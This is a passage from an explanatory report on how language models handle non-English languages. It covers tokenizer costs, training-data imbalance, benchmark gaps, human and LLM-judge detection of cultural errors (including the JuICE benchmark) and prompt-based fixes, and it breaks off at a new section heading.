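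Some developers deliberately add machine-translated text to their training data. *Multilingual Language Model Pretraining using Machine-translated Data* (2025) describes a corpus covering ten languages, made by splitting high-quality English web documents into sentences, translating each sentence separately and reassembling the documents. The researchers hypothesised that the translations would keep enough of each language's patterns to help a model that has little other text to learn from. This is reasonable for vocabulary and basic grammar, but a Welsh version of an American lesson on government teaches a model Welsh words for American institutions, and sentence-by-sentence translation keeps the English order of the argument.

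Text from chatbots, by contrast, is now more common in English. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates that in August 2026, 32.8% of English-only pages contained text that AI had written or edited, compared with 17.0% of pages with no English. In February 2023 the difference was only 0.6 percentage points. English text is therefore contaminated too, but developers have much more of it. If they dropped all the affected pages, English-only pages would still be about 24% of the original total, and pages in all other languages combined, with no English, would be about 31%. The estimate may miss pages that older translation programs produced from human-written text.

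Filtering removes good text along with bad. Developers usually start by identifying each page's language, and a page of sentences like *Mag-meeting tayo bukas* may fail a test for Tagalog because it is partly English. The developers of *Apertus* also removed toxic content, personal information and pages whose owners had opted out of crawling. These are good reasons to remove a page, but some languages lose much more than others. About 1,000 in a billion crawled pages are in Fijian, so a single newspaper opting out could remove a large part of the available Fijian text.

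### How text becomes tokens

Before pretraining, developers build the tokenizer from a sample of text. The most common method works by counting:

1. The vocabulary starts with the 256 possible bytes, the units in which computers store text. An English letter takes one byte, and a letter in Devanagari, the script of Hindi and Marathi, takes three.
2. The program finds the pair of neighbouring units that occurs most often in the sample and adds it to the vocabulary as a new token. In English text, "t" and "h" soon become "th".
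3. It counts again with the new token included, and repeats this until the vocabulary is full, often at 100,000 tokens or more.

When a tokenizer is built from a mostly English sample, common English words become single tokens early. Hindi words become single tokens later, and many never do. "Water is life" typically takes 3 tokens. The Hindi saying जल ही जीवन है (*jal hī jīvan hai*), which means the same, has 10 letters and vowel signs and 3 spaces. A tokenizer with no Hindi tokens would need 33 tokens, three for each letter or sign and one for each space. One with a token for every letter and sign would need 13, and one with a token for each of the four words, with the spaces attached, would need 4. Depending on the tokenizer, the Hindi sentence can therefore take 11 times as many tokens as the English one, or only a third more.

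Real tokenizers fall between these extremes. *The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (2026) compares token counts for the same sentences in Hindi, Marathi and English. The table shows how many tokens Hindi, Marathi and Hinglish (Hindi mixed with English, in Latin letters) take for every English token.

| Tokenizer | Hindi | Marathi | Hinglish |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 4.78 | 5.04 | 1.36 |
| Qwen2.5 | 4.43 | 4.61 | 1.36 |
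| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.81 | 3.00 | 1.34 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 1.79 | 2.14 | 1.33 |

The top row is out of date because OpenAI replaced GPT-4's tokenizer with a larger one when it released GPT-4o. Each ratio is relative to the tokenizer's own English count, so a tokenizer that handles English badly looks better than it should. Small differences between ratios mean little, since *Inherited Weights* (2026) reports ratios of 1.15 and 1.22 for two Portuguese translations of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights run through the same tokenizer.

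Companies that sell access to models charge by the token, so with DeepSeek-V3's tokenizer a Hindi text costs 2.81 times as much to process as its English equivalent. A model can also process only a limited number of tokens at once, and a limit of 100,000 tokens holds only as much content in Hindi as about 36,000 tokens would in English. *The African Language Tax* (2026) reports that Amharic needs 2.47 to 9.68 times as many tokens as English, depending on the tokenizer, while Hausa, which uses Latin letters, needs 1.35 to 1.74 times as many.

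Long chatbot conversations also cost more in French than in English. *The Invisible Language Tax* (2026) calculates the cost of one with Gemini 3.1 Pro, for which Google charges $2 per million input tokens for prompts of up to 200,000 tokens and $4 for longer ones. Each turn adds 5,000 tokens in English, and the researchers assume that French takes 1.41 times as many. The French version reaches the higher price at turn 29, and the English version at turn 41. During the twelve turns in between, the French version costs 2.8 times as much per turn.

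The tokenizer's effect on learning is less clear. When a developer trains for a fixed number of tokens, the model sees less text in a language that the tokenizer splits finely. *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) measures a related effect. The researchers drew the same mix of documents for every tokenizer, but with one built only from English, Tamil's share of the text that the model trained on was 41% smaller than its share of the documents, presumably because long documents reach a length limit sooner when they take more tokens. A tokenizer can therefore further reduce a small language's share of the training text. This does not show that fine splitting itself makes the writing worse, and Burkert and colleagues explicitly treat token counts as a matter of cost, not ability.

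### Sharing one model

A model has a fixed number of parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what it learns, and all its languages share them. The loss of quality in each language as developers add more is called the "curse of multilinguality", a phrase usually credited to a 2019 paper by Conneau and colleagues. But a model can also use what it learns from one language in another. For example, it learns a good deal from Spanish text that is useful in Portuguese.

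Longpre and colleagues measured both effects in 774 training experiments, with models of up to 8 billion parameters. They judged a model by its loss, which is lower the better it predicts text it hasn't seen. To find out whether language A helps language B, they trained one model on B alone for d = 42 billion tokens. They trained another on equal parts of A and B and counted the tokens, σ, that it needed to reach the same loss on B. The transfer score is

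(2d − σ)/d.

If the mixed model needs 84 billion tokens, 42 billion of them are in B, the same number the first model needed, so A made no difference and the score is 0. If it needs only 63 billion, the score is 0.5. If it needs 105 billion, A slowed its learning of B and the score is −0.5.

English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of 30 languages, French for 16 and Spanish for 13, so heavy use of English can also help other languages. Sharing a script mattered even more than sharing a language family. Pairs with the same script averaged −0.23, and other pairs −0.39. Urdu did badly with every partner, even though spoken Urdu is very close to Hindi, which uses a different script. Longpre and colleagues suspect that models transfer much of what they learn through shared pieces of words, so the tokenizer would matter here too. They measured only 80 of the pairs directly and estimated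 the rest from other training results.

One language also often helped another without benefiting in return. French and Spanish benefited each other about equally, but across all pairs, how much language A helped language B was not really related to how much B helped A.

To find the cost of adding languages, the researchers fitted this formula:

L = L∞ + A × K^0.11 / N^α + B × K^(−0.04) / D^β.

L is the loss in one language, K is the number of languages, N is the size of the model, and D is the number of training tokens in that language. L∞, A, B, α and β are constants. These experiments show a mild curse of multilinguality. Doubling the number of languages raises the middle term, which represents the limits of the model's size, by about 8%. It lowers the last term, which represents the limits of the data, by about 3%, because training in one language also helps with others.

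To support four times as many languages without lowering quality in any of them, a developer needs a model 1.4 times as large and 2.74 times as much text in total. Each language then needs about a third less text than before. Training takes 3.8 times as much computation, only slightly less than training four separate models.

Longpre and colleagues gave each language an equal share in these experiments, which chatbot developers are unlikely to do. A low loss also doesn't guarantee good idioms, because loss is an average over all the words in a text.

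### Whose preferences the model learns

In post-training, developers commonly train a second model to predict how people rank answers, then train the chatbot to write answers that the second model scores highly. If most of the ranked answers are in English, English speakers' taste can affect the chatbot's answers in every language. For example, an American might rank an email lower for opening with two lines about the weather, even though a Korean manager may expect them.

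OpenAI reported in 2022 that about 40 contractors had written and ranked answers for InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, and that about 96% of the requests in its training data were in English. The big companies now hire people in many countries through firms such as Toloka and Appen, but they don't say how many answers come from each language. Burkert and colleagues, who work at another such firm, RWS TrainAI, name ten languages that they believe get dedicated post-training from every major laboratory. The list includes Korean and Arabic but not Czech or Indonesian, which have more web pages.

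Public data is no better balanced. On Hugging Face, a site where developers share datasets, English-only datasets make up 57.4% of the total volume and Arabic ones 0.2%, according to *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026). These figures cover every kind of dataset, so they are only weak evidence about rankings in particular.

A language can have plenty of text and still lack this kind of human work. *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* (2026) argues that Persian is short of annotation, not text. Persian made up 0.70% of pages in a July 2026 crawl, slightly more than Arabic's 0.65%. Comparing the two languages would be a good test of how much post-training matters, because they have similar amounts of web text and the same basic script but apparently get very different amounts of attention from developers.

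### How wide the gap is now

The gap between languages on exam questions has almost disappeared for the strongest models. Anthropic's *Multilingual support* reports its current models' results on Global-MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in school and university subjects available in 42 languages. Each figure is a percentage of the same model's English score.

| Language | Fable 5.2 | Opus 5.5 | Sonnet 5.5 | Haiku 5.5 |
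|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yoruba | 98.5 | 96.3 | 93.6 | 87.0 |
| Swahili | 99.2 | 98.3 | 96.9 | 94.0 |
| Hindi | 99.4 | 99.2 | 98.5 | 96.6 |
| Spanish | 99.8 | 99.3 | 99.0 | 98.1 |

In Anthropic's earlier table, no model got above 80.3% in Yoruba, and the weakest got 52.7%. That table used a different translation of the exam, which may explain some of the improvement, but probably not most of it. Haiku 5.5, the cheapest model, still does noticeably worse in Yoruba than in English. If it got 90% right in English, it would get 78% right in Yoruba, making more than twice as many mistakes.

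Independent tests show a wider gap. Burkert and colleagues had 53 models translate English sentences into 29 languages and back. Three language models then rated the results against the originals, with scores converted to a scale from 0 to 1. The average of these ratings correlated well (0.78) with that of three professional linguists. Across all 53 models, Portuguese averaged 0.89, German 0.88 and French 0.87, while Guarani averaged 0.31, Quechua 0.30 and Fijian 0.29. These averages include models from 2024, and the best recent ones reached about 0.74 across the ten low-resource languages. The newest model tested came out in June 2026, so today's best models probably score higher.

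Neither test measures idiomatic writing. To answer an exam question in Yoruba, a model only has to understand it and choose a letter, so it could reason entirely in English and never write a Yoruba sentence. The exam is also largely a translation of an English one, so most of its content is familiar from English text. A model whose Swahili score is 99% of its English score may well be able to explain photosynthesis to a Swahili speaker, but the score doesn't show whether it would write *chochea moyo* in an advertisement.

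Translating from English into another language and back requires writing, but the scoring can favour less idiomatic phrasing. The Swedish *Låt oss ta en titt* will come back into English perfectly as "Let's take a look", while the more idiomatic *Kom så kollar vi* might return as "Come on, let's check" and lose points. Burkert and colleagues say they measure meaning, not style.

*Global PIQA* (2025) avoids the problem of translated content because more than 350 researchers in over 65 countries wrote its questions about everyday life for 141 languages and varieties. Open models generally did worse than proprietary ones. But this benchmark too tests comprehension rather than writing, and it has only 100 questions per variety, so a score of 90% has a margin of error of about six points either way. The best comparison for writing is still *TALES*, where older models made four times as many errors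 in low-resource Indian languages as in English.

### Does more text mean better output?

Across the 29 languages in the translation test, the average score correlates strongly (0.86) with the logarithm of a language's share of Common Crawl. This means that a tenfold increase in share goes with about the same gain in score, whether from 0.001% to 0.01% or from 0.1% to 1%. Between Fijian and German, that gain is roughly 0.12 points. Burkert and colleagues checked whether the correlation only reflects the strength of European languages, but it is just as high within the Indo-European family (0.86) and almost as high among the other languages (0.84).

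Even so, this is a correlation. Languages with many web pages also tend to have richer speakers, more dictionaries, better tokenizer coverage and more attention from developers, and any of these could raise the score. *ATLAS* and similar training experiments give stronger evidence that text matters, because they directly varied its amount and mix. Work on translated examples also gives some experimental support for the role of post-training. It is plausible that English speakers' rankings influence tone in other languages, but this has no comparable support so far.

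Quality doesn't always follow the amount of training text. Portuguese has less than half as many pages as German in Common Crawl but scored slightly higher in the translation test, so beyond a certain amount, extra text seems to add little to this skill. *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development* points to Russian, which is second to English in Common Crawl but scores about 10 points lower on a benchmark. Russian is a weaker exception, because English has more than six times as many pages.

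More text can also bring more poor-quality text, such as the machine-generated text that may explain Qwen2's unnatural Chinese. In the translation test, the low-resource languages improved from an average of 0.33 with the oldest models to 0.51 with the newest, which their share of the web can hardly explain. Larger models, better filtering and more post-training are possible reasons, but the test can't separate their effects.

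Maltese is one exception. Its 0.003% share of the pages in Common Crawl would put it at about 0.47 on a straight line between Fijian and German, but it scored 0.74. Maltese is an official language of the European Union, so professional translators produce Maltese versions of many laws and official documents. *MrBERT* reports 1.6 billion tokens of Maltese, more than for Welsh or Irish. Maltese therefore has more text than the crawl suggests, and much of it is good text with an exact English counterpart, which is ideal for learning to translate. This text is less useful for learning how Maltese people write for everyday purposes, such as a baker's advertisement for a village feast.

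## How reliably people and models detect the errors

How many errors readers find in a text depends partly on who they are. It also depends on the task, since agreeing with a criticism is easier than coming up with it.

### Recognising machine-written text

Wang, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?*, asked 19 people to tell human writing from machine writing in nine languages. All were native speakers who studied or worked on language models, because the researchers wanted to measure the best that people can do. The texts came from 16 datasets and included news, student essays, Wikipedia articles and tweets. In most of the tests, annotators saw a human text and a machine text side by side and picked the one they thought was human, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

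Average accuracy was 87.6% over nearly 9,000 examples. Accuracy was 100% for Russian news, 85.2% for Hindi news, 79.7% for Kazakh Wikipedia articles and 50.7% for Vietnamese Wikipedia articles. Most of these figures each came from a single annotator, so the gap between Hindi and Russian may only reflect a difference between the two annotators.

One annotator, who read Arabic tweets one at a time and judged whether a person or a model had written them, was right 50.1% of the time, no better than chance. The tweets were in Egyptian, Moroccan, Levantine and Gulf Arabic. The annotator mistook 85% of GPT-4o's Levantine tweets for human writing, but only 47% of its Egyptian tweets. Someone who speaks one dialect may not notice errors in another.

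Annotators mentioned missing cultural nuance as a cue in Arabic, Japanese, Hindi, Kazakh and Chinese. They also noticed that the machine texts had few names, dates and places. Other cues were unrelated to culture, such as bullet points and stray formatting symbols in the machine texts and typos in the human ones. An annotator can identify a machine text by its asterisks without noticing any odd idioms, so the 87.6% figure doesn't measure how well people detect cultural errors.

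The annotators then wrote new prompts that asked for concrete details and a less formulaic structure. Accuracy fell to 72.5% on the new texts, which covered 13 of the datasets. The new Kazakh articles had more dates and names but still lacked cultural detail.

Ten annotators also said which texts they preferred. They chose between one human text and two machine texts, one from each prompt, or rejected all three, so someone who picked a text at random would choose a machine one two thirds of the time. Wang and colleagues conclude that the annotators favoured machine text in over half of the cases, but random choice would also produce that result. The annotators chose machine text in at least two thirds of cases for the Arabic tweets and the Russian and Arabic summaries, but they often couldn't tell which of those texts was human, so they may have had no preference.

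A reader can also like a text for reasons unrelated to its language. For emotional questions from a Chinese website, three of four annotators preferred the machine's answers, partly because some human answers were mean. A kind answer may still read like a translation from English. If the people who rank answers for post-training judge the same way, their rankings will do little to remove such phrasing.

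### Whether professional writers notice more

Over half of the freelance writers surveyed by Ivanova and colleagues said they could usually recognise machine text. Experience with chatbots seems to help. Wang and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Biyang Guo and colleagues in which frequent users of language models averaged over 90%, while people who had rarely or never used one got 48% in English and 54% in Chinese. They also cite Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), who found that people who often use ChatGPT for writing tasks were almost always right, even about paraphrased text. These results concern familiarity with chatbots, so a novelist who has never used one may do no better than anyone else.

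Professional readers can identify weaknesses in a chatbot's language. For *Can ChatGPT Translate Like a Pro?*, Sulaiman, Zainudin and Haroon had 13 raters from the Malaysian Translators Association assess English–Malay translations using the criteria of a professional certification exam. The raters ranked a professional translator first, ChatGPT second and a novice third. ChatGPT came close to the professional in fluency and accuracy of meaning but was weaker in idioms and cultural adaptation. Because the study included only one professional and one novice, the ranking may reflect those two people more than translators in general.

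In a 2024 contest between GPT-4 and the Argentine novelist Patricio Pron, Guillermo Marco and colleagues had each propose 30 titles and write short texts for all 60. Critics and literary scholars clearly preferred Pron's texts, and they rated GPT-4's Spanish texts below its English ones. GPT-4 is now an old model, so the result is mainly of historical interest.

Neither the Malay study nor the Pron contest gave the same texts to ordinary readers, so they can't show whether professionals detect more errors than other native speakers. Professionals plausibly do, since editors practise finding faults and can think of alternatives. But if an editor marked ten phrases and an ordinary reader marked only six of them, the other four might be errors the reader missed or phrases that only an editor minds, such as *Festivalfeeling pur*. A fair comparison would ask a third group of readers about those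 four. Editing experience probably matters less for mistakes about customs. An Egyptian cook, for example, may be better than an Egyptian copywriter at noticing the wrong foods for suhoor.

### How *JuICE* collected its errors

*JuICE* tests the harder task of finding the errors. Its researchers built the collection in four steps:

1. Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5 mini and Qwen3 wrote stories, creative ideas and how-to advice of up to 400 words. There are 150 answers for the United States, in English, and 150 in English and 150 in the main language for each of South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh. That makes 1,050.
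2. Another model corrected the grammar, spelling and punctuation, so that surface mistakes wouldn't dominate the annotation.
3. Two native speakers read each answer independently, marked what seemed wrong, explained why and rated how serious it was. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 did the marking task too.
4. Native speakers checked the marks. The second annotator checked each mark by the first and vice versa, and both checked the models' marks. An error stayed in only if everyone who checked it agreed.

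The 44 annotators and two models marked 7,470 error spans, about seven per answer, and 40.5% of these were thick errors, which need cultural interpretation. Thick errors made up 46.5% of the spans that people marked, 39.1% of those that Gemini 3 Pro marked and 24.0% of those that GPT-5.1 marked. The researchers take this as a sign that people are more sensitive to thick errors.

The number of marks complicates this conclusion. The table shows how many errors people and models marked per answer, on average, before the check, and how often the second annotator accepted the first annotator's marks.

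| Country and language | People | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.1 | Human marks accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, English | 2.44 | 1.55 | 1.65 | 64% |
| South Korea, Korean | 1.93 | 4.90 | 3.13 | 79% |
| South Korea, English | 2.02 | 4.80 | 2.49 | 82% |
| Indonesia, Indonesian | 3.46 | 3.88 | 3.78 | 72% |
| Indonesia, English | 2.02 | 4.38 | 2.29 | 76% |
| Bangladesh, Bengali | 2.92 | 9.47 | 6.57 | 87% |
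| Bangladesh, English | 1.00 | 4.99 | 2.91 | 73% |

Outside the United States, both models marked more errors than people did, and native speakers accepted an average of 87% to 93% of the models' marks. Across all settings, Gemini averaged 4.85 marks per answer and people averaged 2.26. If 39.1% of Gemini's marks and 46.5% of the human ones were thick errors, Gemini found about 1.9 thick errors per answer and people found about 1.1. The human figure is probably for one annotator, so two annotators together might have found about as many as Gemini. Thick errors made up a larger share of the human marks partly because people marked fewer thin errors.

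By the same averages, a single reader misses most of the errors. The final collection has 7.1 errors per answer, so someone who marks 2.26 can have found at most a third of them. Some annotators may have noticed small faults and left them unmarked, since they rated only about a quarter of the errors they did mark as highly serious. They may also have accepted some of the models' marks too readily, because fluent explanations are easy to agree with. Still, if a native speaker reads a text once and finds nothing wrong, that is weak evidence that it has no errors.

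### How LLM judges scored

The researchers then used the 7,470 errors as an answer key for ten LLM judges. A judge rarely marks exactly the same words as the key, so the scoring allows partial matches. Two spans match if the words they share make up more than 20% of all the words they cover together.

For example, an Indonesian story contains the phrase "The scent of jasmine, typically a harbinger of peace". If the error marked in the key is "a harbinger of peace" (4 words) and a judge marks "scent of jasmine, typically a harbinger" (6 words), the two spans share 2 words and together cover 8. The overlap is 2/8 = 0.25, which is enough for the judge to get credit. If the judge had instead marked "The scent of jasmine, typically a", the spans would share 1 word out of 9, and the overlap of 0.11 would be too small.

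The rule ignores the judge's reason, so a judge that objected to the jasmine phrase as bad grammar would also get credit. The researchers chose 0.2 because it best reproduced a language model's decisions about whether two marks described the same problem, but the two methods still disagreed fairly often (an F1 of 0.79), so small differences between judges don't mean much.

| Judge | Precision | Recall | F1 |
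|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.44 |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 0.59 | 0.34 | 0.43 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.25 |

For every 100 errors in the key, Gemini 3.1 Pro finds about 55 and flags about 64 other spans that aren't in the key. Some of those 64 may be real errors that the key misses. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemma 4 flag far fewer spans, and a larger share of their flags are correct. An editor who wants a list of things to check might prefer Gemini, but Gemma would be better for correcting flagged text automatically.

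Judges from Google and OpenAI have an advantage here because earlier models from both companies helped produce the answer key. The researchers therefore also scored the judges only on errors that people had found. No judge found more than 48% of these, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's recall fell from 0.55 to 0.46. The best F1 on this subset was only 0.26, but that figure is misleadingly low because real errors that only a model had found count as false positives when a judge flags them.

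Recall also depended on the type of error. Among the six best judges, it ranged from 0.36 to 0.72 for explicit linguistic errors and from 0.38 to 0.69 for cultural inaccuracies. It was lower for connotation (0.25 to 0.55) and specificity (0.28 to 0.47), and lowest for missing context (0.19 to 0.31). Recall for missing context was just as low (0.10 to 0.31) in a separate test where judges only had to say whether a given sentence contained an error, so the lack of an obvious place to mark these errors doesn't seem to explain the low scores.

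Weaker judges show a smaller gap between thick and thin errors because they miss many errors of every kind. Averaged over 14 models, recall was only 3 to 10 percentage points lower for thick errors than for thin ones, depending on the country and language. Developers who use a small, cheap judge can therefore expect it to miss some misspellings too.

Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 were both about 85% accurate on the sentence test, which looks much better but is only slightly above what a program would score by always answering "no error". The published scores imply that about 18% of the sentences contain an error, so such a program would be right about 82% of the time. Claude Opus 4.7 found only 24% of the faulty sentences.

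F1 scores aren't comparable across countries. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.62 in Bengali and 0.30 in American English, though it surely doesn't know Bangladesh better than the United States. The Bengali answers had many surface mistakes, which are easier to find, and models had contributed far more error marks there. Comparing models within one language is fairer, and local models did poorly. EXAONE 4.5, from the South Korean company LG, scored 0.24 in Korean, compared with Gemini's 0.48.

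### Checking facts instead

One alternative to an LLM judge is to look up every cultural claim. From the sentence "She hurried downstairs where her mother had made paratha and lentil soup", a program might extract the claims that Bangladeshis eat paratha and lentil soup for breakfast and that houses there often have several storeys. It then searches for evidence and flags whatever it can't confirm. *JuICE* tested this method and reported an F1 of 0.20 with Wikipedia and 0.12 with Google Search, both lower than the scores of all ten LLM judges. Part of the reason may be that the answer key includes linguistic errors, which a fact-checker can't find.

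A more basic problem is that a true statement can be used in the wrong context. One answer discussed *han*, a Korean word for a deep collective sorrow, when describing funerals. The search confirmed that *han* is a Korean concept of grief, but annotators objected because the word refers to a much broader historical feeling, not mourning for the dead. Native speakers found cultural errors in 2,122 sentences where the search had supported a claim.

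### Telling judges what to look for

The researchers also gave the judge definitions of the error categories and annotated examples. For Gemma 4, this raised recall from 0.34 to 0.39 and lowered precision from 0.60 to 0.52. For every 100 errors in the key, the judge found four to five more and flagged about twelve more spans that weren't in the key. F1 rose by 0.01, less than it varied between versions of the prompt.

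Recall rose by 6.8 percentage points for thick errors and 4.5 for thin ones, a difference that the change in overall F1 does not show. When the prompt contained only examples of thin errors, recall fell in four of the five thick categories, perhaps because the judge treated the examples as a description of the whole task.

The same prompts raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's recall for thick cultural errors by 12 points, while its overall F1 fell slightly. This is a reasonable trade only if a native speaker, who can reject a bad flag in seconds, will review the output. The gain suggests that the model already had some relevant knowledge it wasn't applying, although flagging more text could also raise recall.

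### Metrics that prefer literal idioms

Translation companies and researchers often use automatic metrics, programs that give each translation a single score. *The Lay of the Land in Idiom-Translation Quality Estimation* tested whether these metrics score idiomatic translations higher than literal ones. The researchers collected 163 English sentences containing an idiom, each paired with a literal and an idiomatic translation into one of nine languages. For "That name doesn't ring a bell", the literal Spanish version is *Ese nombre no toca una campana*, which refers to an actual bell. The idiomatic version is *Ese nombre no me suena*, literally "that name doesn't sound to me".

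Eleven metrics and ten language models scored the translations without seeing a correct version. The researchers divided the average score for literal translations by the average for idiomatic ones, so a result above 1 means the system rated the literal versions better. For metrics that count errors, they inverted the ratio. The table shows three of the metrics, then three of the language models.

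| System | Greek | Arabic | French | Spanish | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XCOMET-XL | 2.30 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.04 | 0.91 |
| XCOMET-XXL | 1.13 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| MetricX-24 XXL | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| OLMo 3 (32B) | 1.60 | 1.32 | 1.07 | 0.99 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3 (32B) | 1.18 | 1.04 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.28 |

XCOMET-XL gave the literal Greek translations more than twice the score of the idiomatic ones. Only Gemma 4 (31B) and the two larger MetricX-24 models preferred idiomatic translations in all nine languages. Larger models usually did better than smaller ones from the same family, probably because a model must have memorised an idiom to recognise it. But OLMo 3, whose training covered fewer languages, did much worse than Gemma at about the same size.

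A further test used three-sentence texts, each in four versions with zero to three sentences translated literally. A good system should rank the versions from fewest literal sentences to most. Kendall's tau scores this ranking as the number of pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs. Four versions make six pairs, so one misordered pair gives (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. Gemma averaged 0.95 in both Arabic and French, while the largest MetricX-24 model averaged only 0.36 in Arabic and 0.39 in French. It could tell the version with no literal sentences from the fully literal one, but often could not rank the versions in between.

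Most of the languages had only 15 sentences, and the longer texts combine those same sentences, so the exact ratios could change with other idioms. The researchers tested no proprietary models. But the literal translations are deliberately absurd, which should have made the test easy. A company that used XCOMET-XL to choose between two Greek translations would often publish the worse one, and if it used the scores to select training examples, it would teach its next model to translate idioms word for word.

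Gemma's results here are nearly perfect, but its recall in *JuICE* was 0.34. A bell that doesn't belong in the sentence is much easier to notice than a coffee shop where readers expect a tea stall. So a judge that passes a test of idioms may still miss most of the errors in a story.

### Judges in low-resource languages

Researchers often trust LLM judges in languages where nobody has checked them. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* reviewed 33 papers that used such judges in multilingual or low-resource settings. In 23 of them, the researchers compared the judge with human ratings or known answers in at least one language, but they often left out the languages where a check was most needed. One team built a judge for five languages and compared it with human ratings only in English. Eight papers had no check at all, and three of those judged text in low-resource languages,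 including Nepali and Yoruba. Ten papers used only GPT models as judges.

The review covers one archive of research papers up to November 2025, so practice may have improved since. The studies it cites give good reasons for checking:

- Fu and Liu (2025) measured how consistent judges are across 25 languages and got an average Fleiss' kappa of about 0.3, where 1 is perfect. Consistency was worst in low-resource languages, and larger models weren't reliably better.
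- Watts and colleagues (2024) found that judges agreed less with people in Bengali and Odia, and on answers with culturally specific content.
- Hada and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4 tended to give higher scores than people did when the human raters disagreed, especially in low-resource languages and those with non-Latin scripts.

A newer judge, GPT-5.2, erred in the opposite direction. *AFRILANGTUTOR* (Belay, Nahin and colleagues, 2026) compared its scores with those of native speakers for lessons on ten African languages. On 100 samples, GPT-5.2 gave lower scores than the native speakers on most criteria, especially teaching quality and linguistic and cultural accuracy. The gap was smaller for coherence, which a reader can judge without knowing much about the language. The lessons are mainly in English, with words and phrases from the African languages, so the result may not apply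 to text written entirely in Yoruba or Zulu.

Belay and colleagues suggest that GPT-5.2 scores the lessons too low, but the native speakers may have been lenient and the model right. Average scores can't show which is true, and two raters can have the same average while disagreeing about every lesson. A judge that consistently scores too low would still rank two tutoring models correctly, but the gap between GPT-5.2's scores and the native speakers' was larger in Yoruba and Zulu, so comparing scores across languages would be risky. Correcting every judge by the same amount wouldn't work, since GPT-4 scored too high and GPT-5.2 apparently scored too low.

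### When readers disagree

All these tests treat human judgment as the standard, although people disagree too. The formula for Cohen's kappa is:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

The people who sorted errors into the categories of *JuICE* had a kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, of 0.59. Two people would get this score if, for example, they put 66% of errors in the same category and would match on 17% by chance. Agreement between people and the model that sorted the rest was nearly the same, at 0.56. Models can therefore classify an error about as consistently as people once somebody has found and explained it.

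Annotators sometimes disagree because one of them is tired and overlooks a misspelling, or marks a phrase that would have seemed fine the day before. More readers or a second look would remove much of this noise. Annotators also disagree because of real differences between their communities, which more readers would only make clearer. The review of multilingual judges mentions unfamiliarity with a text's dialect as one cause of disagreement, and recommends that researchers report which population their raters represent.

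Suppose ten Javanese readers and ten readers from Sumatra read the sentence about jasmine, and nine of the Javanese readers object but only two of the others do. Overall, 55% object. The same share would notice a misspelling if five readers in one group and six in the other caught it, but only the misspelling is an error for everybody. With two annotators per answer, *JuICE* can't distinguish these cases. Its rule that all annotators must agree removes many careless marks, but it also removes errors that only one community would notice.

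The choice of annotators adds to the problem. Outside the United States, all of them were under 45. Nine of the ten Koreans were women and 13 of the 14 Bangladeshis were men, so differences between the Korean and Bangladeshi errors could partly reflect differences in what young women and young men notice.

Researchers could separate the two kinds of disagreement without much extra work. They could give some readers the same text again after a few weeks, since marks that change between readings are mostly noise. They could also recruit several readers from each region and age group to see whether the remaining disagreement varies by region or age. Where it does, the answer key should record who objected instead of dropping the error. An advertiser addressing all of Indonesia would want to know that nine of ten Javanese readers associate the scent with a funeral, even if most people elsewhere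 see nothing wrong with it.

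## What reduces the errors

Users can change only the prompt, but developers can also change the training examples, the pretraining text and the tests they use to compare versions of a model. Researchers have found that several of these changes help, but they have rarely checked whether readers then find fewer errors in finished texts.

### Adding context to the prompt

Describing the audience in a prompt can help a model choose suitable words. For example, if a request for a festival advertisement mentions an Austrian village of 800 people, most of whom know each other, that information favors *du* over *Sie* and *Jänner* over *Januar*. Many professional writers already do this. In Tenzer and colleagues' test of English–Japanese email translations, the benefit was small, at most 0.3 points out of 7.

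Naming the user's country in the prompt helps models answer cultural questions, but Veselovsky and colleagues found that it also made stories more alike and more stereotyped. They therefore changed the internal computations of Gemma 2 (9B) instead of the prompt, much as Schut and colleagues did. The change used a vector made from pairs of prompts that differed in cultural context. The resulting stories were as varied as those from prompts that didn't name a country, and an LLM judge rated them less stereotyped. Developers could build this method into a chatbot, but users can't apply it themselves.

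Users can also put local knowledge in the prompt. Tonga and colleagues had GPT-4o write chains of if-then statements about daily life in several countries, such as the steps from a proposal to a wedding in Indonesia. Three small models then wrote English stories set in China, Indonesia or Egypt, with or without a relevant chain in the prompt. Two people rated each story from 1 to 10 for how accurately it reflected the country's customs and values. The average rose from 6.7 without a chain to 7.9 with one, and scores improved in all nine combinations of model and country. Five isolated facts from another collection raised the average only to 7.0. The order of events may therefore matter, although the two collections also differ in other ways.

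The small models were using knowledge from a much stronger one. Today's best chatbots would probably gain less from notes they could have written themselves, but they might still benefit from a local writer's notes on a particular village. In most cases, the chains also helped less when the models wrote in the local language, which most local readers would want.

General advice such as "think step by step" is less reliable. In multiple-choice tests by Tonga and colleagues, it lowered small models' accuracy by about 4 percentage points on Indonesian culture and 5 on Arab culture. Miao and colleagues found that telling stronger models to work out the user's background helped them choose the right units. The two results don't conflict, because the second instruction is more specific and the models were different.

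### Asking in the target language

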